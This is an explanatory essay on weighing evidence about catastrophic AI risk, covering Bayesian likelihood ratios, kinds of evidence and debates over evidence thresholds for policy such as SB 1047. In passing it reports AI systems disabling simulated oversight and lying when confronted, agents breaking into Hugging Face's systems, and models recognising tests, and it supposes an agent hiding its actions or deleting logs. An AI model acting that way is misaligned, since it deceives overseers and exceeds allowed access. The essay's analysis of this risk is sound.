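# Weighing weak and strong evidence about the risk from advanced AI

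## What the dispute is about and what kinds of evidence there are

Catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that future AI systems will kill a very large number of people or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Researchers, governments and AI companies disagree about how likely this is and which kinds of evidence should count. No such catastrophe has happened, so the case for expecting one rests mostly on arguments, forecasts, rough models, laboratory demonstrations and a few incidents, rather than on replicated studies. Some people conclude that the case is too weak to act on, while others think it would be reckless to wait for stronger evidence.

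### The claim and why nobody can test it directly

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. They add a third outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still live in material comfort.

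Deliberate misuse is one of several routes to these outcomes, but much of the argument about evidence concerns loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the usual argument in four steps. First, some AI systems become capable enough to pose the risk. Second, some of those systems develop goals that conflict with human goals. Third, some of these seek power to pursue those goals, which is known as misaligned power-seeking. Fourth, this power-seeking permanently disempowers humans.

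Opinions about the risk from advanced AI range from near-certainty to dismissal. 80,000 Hours says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that losing control of AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The organisation, which gives career advice, has ranked this risk first among the world's problems since 2016. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Some critics object to the evidence itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and that the real danger is surveillance and concentrated power. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that a claim without testable hypotheses is closer to religion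 than to science.

Andreessen has a point about testing. The systems in question do not exist yet, and experiments on today's systems show only how today's systems behave. Extinction could happen only once, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A realistic test might also create the danger it was meant to measure. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where they argue that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible under responsible research practices. To learn whether a system would copy itself beyond its developer's reach, someone would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. Models have also become better at telling a test from ordinary use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

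The same obstacles make it hard to prove that AI is safe. *‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026) reports a warning from a United Nations expert panel that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will not violate instructions.

Researchers can still test parts of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that every link in the chain needs its own support, and that evidence for one link does not automatically support the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Hadshar's four steps has a 50% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of about 6%. Even a striking experimental result that raised one step to 90% would raise the whole chain only to about 11%.

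### Rigour, relevance and strength

People who call evidence "good" or "weak" may mean its rigor, its relevance, or its strength. Evidence is rigorous if it comes from a method that others can check and that would probably have exposed an error, such as a replicated controlled study. Other evidence, such as an anecdote or an untested model, is non-rigorous. Relevance is how closely the thing observed bears on the claim at issue, whatever the quality of the method. Strength is how far the evidence should move a belief. The likelihood ratio measures this, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

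In 2025, leading AI systems reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Anyone with the training can check the answers, so this is a rigorous test of mathematical ability. But it has almost no relevance to motives, because a system that would resist its makers could score as well as one that would obey them.

An incident in the summer of 2026 had the opposite profile. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system outside the laboratory. Few observations could be closer to the claim,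 but the method is weaker because this was a single event that nobody had designed as a study. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was to cover a specific set of questions, not fully investigate the causes.

The strength of evidence depends on the claim it is used to support, so an experiment can be repeatable and relevant but still be weak evidence for a particular claim. Bengio and colleagues describe repeatable laboratory experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. But the instruction alone might produce this behaviour, whether or not a model has goals of its own. The result is therefore weak evidence that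 models have such goals, though it is strong evidence that they can disable oversight of this kind.

A grade for the quality of evidence therefore can't replace a probability. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the property's full scope and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They labelled a study's evidence "speculative" if it failed any of these criteria. Their overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which they say describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of likelihood. They acknowledge that under their rule, a positive finding in a somewhat artificial setting can receive the same label as a study that found nothing. Those two results would have different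 likelihood ratios.

### How evidence moves a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

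A person starts with a prior, the probability before the new evidence, of 10% that a company's next AI agent will hide some of its actions from the people overseeing it. The numbers are again invented. A research team publishes a careful study of how well the agent translates contracts, and two other teams replicate it. The agent gets a high score, which was 80% likely whether or not it will hide its actions. The study is excellent, but it doesn't help answer whether the agent will hide its actions, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the belief stays at 10%.

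Now an engineer mentions over lunch that the agent's previous version deleted a log of its own actions. There is no written record. The person judges that they had a 30% chance of hearing such a story if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the person's belief in the claim rises to 25%.

The lunchtime story was some evidence even unchecked, but rigour still matters because it changes the ratio. Suppose that in both cases 5 of those percentage points came from mistakes, such as an engineer misreading the log. An investigation that confirmed the deletion and ruled out mistakes would leave 25% against 5%, which would raise the ratio to 5 and the belief to about 36%.

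The rule also applies to missing evidence. In 2023 Hadshar found no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. That absence would count heavily against the claim if the systems of the time should have shown such behavior, but Hadshar thought it plausible that they were not yet capable or goal-directed enough. On that view, the absence was to be expected whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

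This arithmetic is easy, but nobody has measured the two probabilities in the ratio for most of the evidence about AI catastrophe. People therefore have to judge them, and their judgments differ. Anyone combining several weak items of evidence also has to judge whether the items are independent.

### The kinds of evidence in use

The quality of evidence varies a good deal from one AI risk to another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a distinction between risks with clear and established evidence of harm, such as scams and privacy violations, and risks with unclear but growing evidence, such as loss of control and AI-enabled biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The table lists the main kinds of evidence in the debate.

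| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Whether changing one factor changes how a system or its users behave | Whether the effect holds for other systems or outside the experiment |
| Benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks | How models compare on those tasks and how fast scores rise | Whether a model does as well on real work, or what it would do with its abilities |
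| Laboratory demonstration | That a behaviour can occur in at least one artificial setting | How often it occurs in ordinary use |
| Incident | That a failure happened under real conditions | How common such failures are and, often, what caused this one |
| Expert survey | What informed people believe and how widely they differ | Whether they are right |
| Forecast | A dated prediction that others can later score | Its own accuracy in advance, unless the forecaster has a record on similar questions |
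| Model-based estimate, a number computed from explicit assumptions | What follows from the assumptions and which of them matter most | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Conceptual argument | What follows from stated premises, even for systems that nobody has built | Whether real systems fit the premises |
| Analogy | A mechanism or a frequency worth considering, from a set of past cases (a reference class) | Whether the new case belongs with the old ones |
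| Scenario | One coherent path to an outcome and the points where it might break | How probable that path is |

Evidence of the same kind can vary in strength. Benchmarks produce exact numbers, but a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks, without improving its wider ability. This objection appears in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good. The post also compares home-made predictive models of AI progress to city budgets for a new railway, where supporters and opponents can each get the answer they want by changing an assumption, such as how many drivers will switch to the train. One commenter replied that published science is messy too, and that researchers still learn from animal studies even though these do not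 precisely replicate human disease.

Conceptual arguments carry unusual weight in this field. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them a sceptic. One tentatively attributed 60% of the weight to theoretical or conceptual arguments and 40% to empirical examples. Another agreed that the details of what AI systems could do at the time were not very important to their view. An interviewee also conceded to critics that the evidence was "a weaker form of evidence that's easier to spoof" than the kind that normally supports expensive policies. The interviews date from 2023, and experiments and incidents have since added much evidence.

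Some theoretical work does meet the standard of rigour. Uuk and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that, for agents trained by reward, most possible reward schemes make it optimal to seek power by keeping many options open. Anyone who can follow the proof can check it, but its relevance remains uncertain because trained systems may not behave like the optimal agents in the theorem.

### Two errors and four positions

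One mistake is to exclude evidence that matters. A person who ignores the engineer's story because it is only a story treats a ratio of 3 as a ratio of 1, and stays at 10% when the evidence supports 25%. On a larger scale, this mistake gives more weight to risks that are easy to study. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence for regulation can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks.

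The opposite error is to overweight weak evidence. Suppose a vivid scenario deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would move a 10% belief to about 12%. A reader who is carried along by the story and treats the ratio as 10 ends up at 53%. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to scenarios on these grounds, because someone can always write another story with a different ending.

People on either side of the debate can make either error. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, mostly without disaster, and a rule against informal evidence would exclude that reassuring experience too. Someone who relies heavily on a model's good behaviour in a test that it may have recognised as a test is overweighting weak evidence of safety. The UN panel tried to avoid both errors in its brief on the Hugging Face incident. It neither predicted a severe loss of control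 nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

What to do is a further question, on which people with the same beliefs can differ. Bengio and colleagues call the problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": early action may be useless or harmful, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* contains a similar warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. There are four main positions on how to proceed:

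- Only well-tested evidence should guide action, so drastic measures against AI risk should wait for studies that have survived scrutiny and replication.
- Decision-makers should count all relevant evidence in proportion to its strength, with no minimum quality that evidence must reach before it may count.
- Weak evidence should count, but people should pull the estimates they draw from it back towards their prior, and pull harder the noisier the estimate is.
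- The standard of evidence should depend on the action, so that a cheap measure that helps to gather more evidence needs less support than a costly or irreversible one.

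## The view that only well-tested evidence should guide action

People who hold this view want evidence to meet a minimum standard of quality before it counts towards a decision. A worrying argument or a suggestive experiment that falls below the standard can justify more research, but not halting AI development or moving large sums of money. They support this rule partly because people can easily find weak evidence for almost anything, and partly because of what a government owes to those whose freedom it restricts.

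### Stories, home-made models and mismatched evidence

The January 2026 forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* states this view, and its author defends it at length in the comments. The post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policymaking, which includes findings from high-quality studies but excludes opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. The author judges a result by whether it holds up after other researchers have criticised it and tried to replicate it, rather than by whether it passed peer review before publication. In the experience of the author, who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, peer review removes the worst papers but misses grave errors in others.

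The post is mainly about predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive soon. Many of these predictions are presented as stories. *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario with predictive models attached, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a similar scenario and many parables. A story is persuasive when each event seems to follow naturally from the one before, but it is evidence about the future only if real causes work as they do in the story. Showing that they do requires separate support.

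In one parable from the book, a king threatens to execute any alchemist who tries and fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many alchemists try anyway. The post's author thought the gold stood for godlike AI, which nobody can make, and the king's threat for the bankruptcy that awaits AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, and the king for an AI that kills everyone. Because the parable fits the sceptic's view and the pessimist's equally well, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it gives little reason to favour either.

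The post also objects to home-made predictive models on the grounds that putting guesses through a formula still leaves them guesses. It advises people outside a field to be very sceptical of any predictive model that lacks academic consensus behind it. One commenter replied that the post's own case against *AI 2027* consisted of links to two blog posts, which are not an academic consensus either. The author conceded this and said that a new model can be good, but took the lack of wider adoption as a sign that scientists do not regard this one as a solid foundation. That inference is weak, because most academics may never have examined the model.

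The post also objects to what it calls evidence mismatch, in which people use proof of one thing as proof of another. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the near future of AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued from models' high-school-level performance on some tasks to PhD-level performance on all of them. METR's widely cited measure of how long a task AI can complete draws on a limited range of tasks, many of them in programming, where a computer can check the answers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about AGI uses indicators that a narrower system could arguably satisfy, so even an accurate forecast might not be about AGI. Researchers can fix a mismatch by testing the other tasks directly. The objection applies equally to a careful study that finds today's models harmless.

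The author argued in the comments that without a threshold, any belief has some support. A creationist can call the existence of complex life "limited evidence" for a designer. If limited evidence is enough, the creationist can add a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward or punishment should decide how a person acts. People could then demand money for almost any cause. The creationist's evidence can be answered without a threshold. Evolution would also produce complex life, so someone who weighs the evidence correctly will give it little weight. But many people do not weigh evidence correctly, and a fixed threshold protects them from their own misjudgements. The wager is harder to answer by weighing evidence alone, because a large enough stake can make up for almost any lack of evidence.

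The post sets a less strict threshold than its title suggests. Preliminary studies may guide decisions about which research to fund, since their findings are worth checking. The author also supports preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of Finland's general crisis preparations, which cost little and would help in many emergencies. The author requires more evidence for drastic action aimed specifically at AI, and considers existential risk an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

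### What a government owes to people who disagree

A threshold for evidence can also be justified politically, regardless of how well people weigh evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply that explanation.

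Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to reason from the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do. Another is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Forecasters can combine these two for asteroid risk, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable events and no adequate theory. That leaves the third way, the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show who is right about an unprecedented one. In their view, an official who relied on such an estimate could not justify the decision to a citizen who did not already share the fear.

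Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a burdensome policy is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts helpful. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

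The essay places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Because they rely on high estimates of the risk, it examines reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and sets aside reasons why they might underestimate it. This is consistent with the principle about freedom. But Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader objected below the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible but need not be helpful if it is high. The objection succeeds against the assertion about restrictions, which is itself a forecast without rigorous support. It is weaker against the claim about legitimacy, which concerns who must give reasons rather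 than who is right.

The people who might die in an AI catastrophe also have interests that a state should protect, and they could reasonably reject the belief that a company's new model is safe. The legitimacy argument therefore favours the company only if the state needs a stronger justification for forbidding a dangerous activity than for allowing it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it does, as many liberals would, but that is a view about political morality that studies of AI cannot settle.

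The two have since developed the position into a wider outlook, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Later that year, Kapoor and several co-authors predicted in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) that existing benchmarks would be exhausted by 2028, but that AI systems would still fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. This gap between benchmark scores and useful work is close to what the forum post calls evidence mismatch.

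In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the earlier essay, replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. They gave three marks of an extraordinary measure:

- It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
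- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, and they place voluntary testing of models before release fairly low on the scale. Their objection to stronger controls is partly practical. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so governments should invest in society's ability to withstand misuse. The 2024 essay had already allowed weaker justification for lower-stakes policies, and the 2026 version makes this explicit by replacing a single threshold with a sliding scale.

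### The standard in a political fight

Legislators applied a similar standard in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the remedy to work, because the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist and developers had no standard tests to confirm that a model might cause critical harm.

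The complaint about the remedy is more persuasive. Someone can think a catastrophe is likely and still doubt that a company should be liable under tests nobody has written. Eight California members of the House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Government Technology reported their view that the bill would create unnecessary economic risks with "very little public safety benefit".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that any California approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science", but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That warning was a conjecture about future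 systems, so the veto relied partly on evidence that was not empirical. Lofgren welcomed the decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data. In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

Newsom vetoed the bill but asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for a science-based analysis of where the most advanced models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. When Wiener promoted a new bill, SB 53, the California State Senate cited the group's finding that evidence of catastrophic risks was growing, and the bill became law in 2025. In this case, the demand for evidence delayed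 legislation by a year but also led experts to produce some of that evidence.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted a stricter rule. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should leave existing regulation as it is until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the new risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Internet worms once posed a new risk of this kind and required a new approach to security. Casado wrote that the discussion about AI still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. He cited two alarms he considered false, over OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and over faked videos in the 2024 US election.

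Casado then concluded that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Those examples concern particular products, and the absence of harm from older models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. Applying the same standard of evidence to both sides would rule out this conclusion as well as the warnings of danger. Casado also acknowledged having a financial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado, speaking about SB 1047 at a conference that month, said "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation".

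### Why courts exclude informative evidence

Someone who is very worried about AI can still want governments to keep a high standard of evidence, for the same reasons courts do. A rumour about where the defendant was on the night of a crime has some bearing on guilt, and an ideal reasoner would consider it. Courts often exclude it anyway, because judges and jurors have biases and the lawyers on each side want to win. Researchers similarly register their plans in advance, publish their methods and submit to criticism from rivals, because it is easier to check whether someone followed a procedure than whether they are honest.

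The debate about AI is prone to bias. Casado's firm profits from AI, and one commenter on the forum post argued that effective altruism has the opposite incentive, because stories of doom attract recruits to its work on catastrophic risks. Excluding weak evidence limits the influence of both incentives. It also leaves facts that people can accept whatever their priors, because the likelihood ratios are large enough to outweigh the differences between those priors.

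The drawback of this view is that it delays action. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change appeared in 1990. Anyone who waited for that kind of official consensus would have had to ignore a broadly correct argument for 94 years.

However, anyone could take advantage of a lower standard. Governments that accepted speculative arguments about AI would find it harder to refuse speculative arguments about vaccines, and cranks with political support might benefit before careful safety researchers did. On this view, looser norms are more likely to produce a vaccine ban than a well-designed AI law. This is a prediction about politics, and no controlled study supports it. Still, a rule of evidence applies to more than the case for which someone proposed it, so a lower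 standard has a real drawback that calculations about AI alone leave out.

### The quarrel over the word "evidence"

Critics of the threshold complain that its supporters treat "no rigorous evidence" as "no evidence". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a letter from industry groups, called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" on the grounds that there were no real-world examples. Lofgren's phrase, "little scientific evidence", was more careful. The forum post begins by accusing people who expect AGI soon of a "thorough lack of any evidence", but it also acknowledges that a few rigorous studies provide a little.

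The longest exchange under the post was about this slide. The post quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s passage on the "evidence dilemma" as an example of the claim that policy does not require evidence. A commenter pointed out that the passage contrasts "limited evidence" with "stronger evidence" and never says that evidence is unnecessary. The author called this hair-splitting, arguing that evidence that does not withstand scrutiny has an expected value near zero and that using it is pseudoscience. The commenter replied that there is a middle category, which includes preliminary studies too recent for anyone to have scrutinised properly.

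The author also argued against that category. Most research is bad, as the rejection rates of journals and conferences suggest, so a study that nobody has checked is probably bad. As an invented example, suppose that a sound study reports a dangerous behaviour 80% of the time if the behaviour exists and 5% of the time if it does not, while an unsound study reports it 60% of the time either way. If 70% of unchecked studies are unsound, a positive report from one of them has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises the probability that the behaviour exists from 10% to about 14%. If criticism and replication reduce the unsound share to 10%, the ratio is about 7.4 and the probability rises from 10% to about 45%.

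Even an unchecked study therefore provides some evidence, whereas a study that has failed scrutiny is known to be unsound and, on these numbers, has a ratio of exactly 1. The author's argument treats the two cases alike. A busy official might sensibly ignore one unchecked report, since little is lost. But ignoring many can lose a lot, because five independent reports of this kind would have a combined ratio of about 8, higher than that of the single well-checked study. The combined ratio would be much lower if the reports all shared the same flaw.

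Defenders have a better argument in the record of institutions with weaker quality control. The commenter had pointed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. Another participant replied that failures of quality control are a reason for more of it. This participant suggested that journal referees would have made *AI 2027* state from the start that its conclusions rested on its authors' judgement, and would probably have refused to publish it. A third added that scientists rush to test surprising claims, such as a recent one about a new superconductor, before anyone demands drastic measures. This participant thought few researchers had tested METR's studies in the same way.

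### Inaction and delay

The commenter also argued that keeping the status quo is a decision with its own consequences, and that if there is no rigorous evidence about AI risk, a decision to do nothing has no more rigorous support than a decision to act. The author answered that people who decline to spend money on AI can instead spend it on a cause whose benefits are well established, such as global health.

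This answer works best for a donor with a fixed budget, but even then, good evidence about one option does not show that it is better than the other. The commenter compared a share that will very likely return between 1% and 2% with one that will return between 0% and 10%. The first is more predictable, but few investors would expect it to earn more. Estimates for the uncertain option may be inflated, and both sides agreed that many projects to reduce AI risk might achieve nothing or do harm. How much to adjust for this has to be calculated, and the adjusted estimates do not always favour the safer option.

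A legislature differs from a charity here because declining to regulate AI does not free up money for malaria nets. Defenders of the threshold must then rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that coercion needs a justification but permission does not. Anyone who rejects that principle will find the status quo reply much stronger for governments than for charities.

A harder problem for the threshold is that strong evidence may arrive too late. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, responded to the 2024 political calls for evidence by arguing that the evidence they seemed to require would be a catastrophe, which nobody should want. Even research on existing systems can fall behind. METR struggled to repeat its controlled trial of AI coding tools with newer models because some developers no longer wanted to risk being assigned to work without AI. Casper and colleagues add that requiring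 strong evidence before regulating can block rules that would reveal that evidence.

Defenders can reply that their threshold permits research and that AI research is well funded, so nothing prevents people from gathering better evidence quickly. The commenter doubted that much of the money goes towards understanding AI's effects on society, and proposed mandatory outside audits of the largest models. The author said that several AI policies deserved support but should not be priorities for effective altruists.

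Researchers may also reach agreement faster than they did on climate change. Fifteen years ago, they could only argue about whether anyone would build AI agents and connect them to the internet. Such agents now exist, and researchers can repeat experiments on them in far less time than it takes to observe a change in the climate. But each new generation of models can make earlier findings out of date, so faster research does not guarantee that the evidence will pass the threshold in time.

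## Counting all relevant evidence in proportion to its strength

People who reject a threshold for evidence still think a careful study should change a belief a lot and a rumour should change it slightly, if at all. They object only to a rule that ignores some evidence because of its type. They would include an anecdote, a survey or a scenario about AI with whatever likelihood ratio it deserves, even if that ratio is 1.05.

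Sentience Institute's *Speculation and intuition as evidence* gives an example from animal advocacy. A large charity must choose between a leafleting programme and a humane education programme, and a flawed experiment favours leafleting. Doubts about the experiment might justify discounting its result to a 0.1% difference between the programmes, but at the charity's size even that could affect thousands of animals.

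### The requirement of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the underlying principle in 1950. His "requirement of total evidence" is that anyone who uses a probability to guide a decision should calculate it from all the relevant evidence they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap regarded the requirement as part of the method for applying inductive logic, which is the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. The logic gives the probability of a claim relative to any body of evidence, but doesn't determine which body of evidence to use.

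*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13, or about 23%. A closer look shows a mark on the back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the chance is now 20%. Both calculations are correct for the evidence they use, but anyone betting on the card would want the one that includes the mark.

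Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes the overall support for a claim, which is its probability given the total evidence, from the support that one item adds. If an AI catastrophe seemed very improbable, an experimental result could double its estimated odds and still leave it improbable. Reporting only the doubling or only the low final probability would mislead readers.

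Nobody could follow Carnap's requirement exactly. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, pointed out that people forecast the weather without listing all their evidence and catch balls without listing any. Researchers sometimes leave out experimental data on purpose because a method that used everything would be unwieldy. A workable version of the requirement has to let people skip evidence that takes too much work to use or is too weak to affect the answer. But it would not let them skip evidence they know is relevant just because it is an anecdote.

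### Why free evidence pays

The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out in 1957 that the requirement also needs a justification. If both probabilities for the card are correct, we need a reason to think one is a better guide to betting. The British statistician I. J. Good gave an answer in 1967. He proved that making a free observation before acting never lowers the expected value of the decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

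Pettigrew (2024) illustrates this with a small case in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. A person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely and has to decide whether to go out. Each number is the value the person places on an outcome.

| | Sun | Wind | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Going out is worth 7 on average, so without more information the person stays in and gets 8. Now suppose they can find out for free whether it is raining. If it is, they stay in and get 8. If it isn't, sun and wind are equally likely, so going out is worth 10 on average and they go out. Before looking, they can expect 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 10, or about 9.3.

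Good's proof has the same structure for any number of acts and results:

value of looking first = sum, over all results, of P(result) × value of the best act given that result

value of acting now = the highest total that any single act can reach when it has to serve for every result

A person who looks at the evidence can choose a different action for each result. They could also ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway, so looking can't have a lower expected value than not looking. Its expected value is higher whenever some possible result would change their choice.

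True evidence can still mislead in a particular case. If it is windy, the person who looks learns that it is not raining, goes out and gets 6, when staying in without looking would have given them 8.

Ramsey had already proved a version of Good's result in the 1920s, in a note unpublished in his lifetime, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains a similar argument.

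The proof is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement is about using evidence a person already has. Good replied, as Torsell explains, that consulting one's own records is also an observation. If doing so takes almost no effort, the same proof applies. An official who leaves a weak study unread therefore gives up expected value if reading it might have changed the decision.

### Where real reasoners differ from the ideal one

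In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the assumptions behind Good's proof, including that the observation does not alter the situation. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Abbott keeps asking whether a match is still dry and Costello finally says he lit it a little while ago to make sure. It could also fail in a realistic escape test for a dangerous AI system.

The person must also be certain that they will revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Otherwise, free evidence can do harm. For example, the reader discussed earlier should raise their belief from 10% to about 12% after reading a vivid scenario, but raises it to 53%. If they would support a drastic measure at anything above 50%, they would have decided better without reading the scenario.

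People misjudge sets of arguments. The Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which participants with little involvement in the subject found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Highly involved participants thought more carefully, and adding weak arguments made them less convinced.

This is a good reason for institutions to restrict evidence, but they can judge each item individually instead of banning whole categories. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence*, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value.

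Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem itself may be false, and that gathering evidence before acting is rational only as a way to make the act depend on the answer to a question. On this view, a legislator who would vote the same way whatever a study of AI found would have no such reason to wait for it.

*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more practical objection. Researchers have studied the effect of minimum wages on unemployment heavily and are still quite uncertain about it, so intuitive arguments about less studied questions deserve much more scepticism. The post concludes that a lack of good studies calls for more uncertainty and does not justify a lower standard of evidence. People who weigh all evidence can accept most of this, because an intuitive argument with a likelihood ratio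 of 1.1 raises a probability of 10% to only about 11%.

### Better evidence and better options

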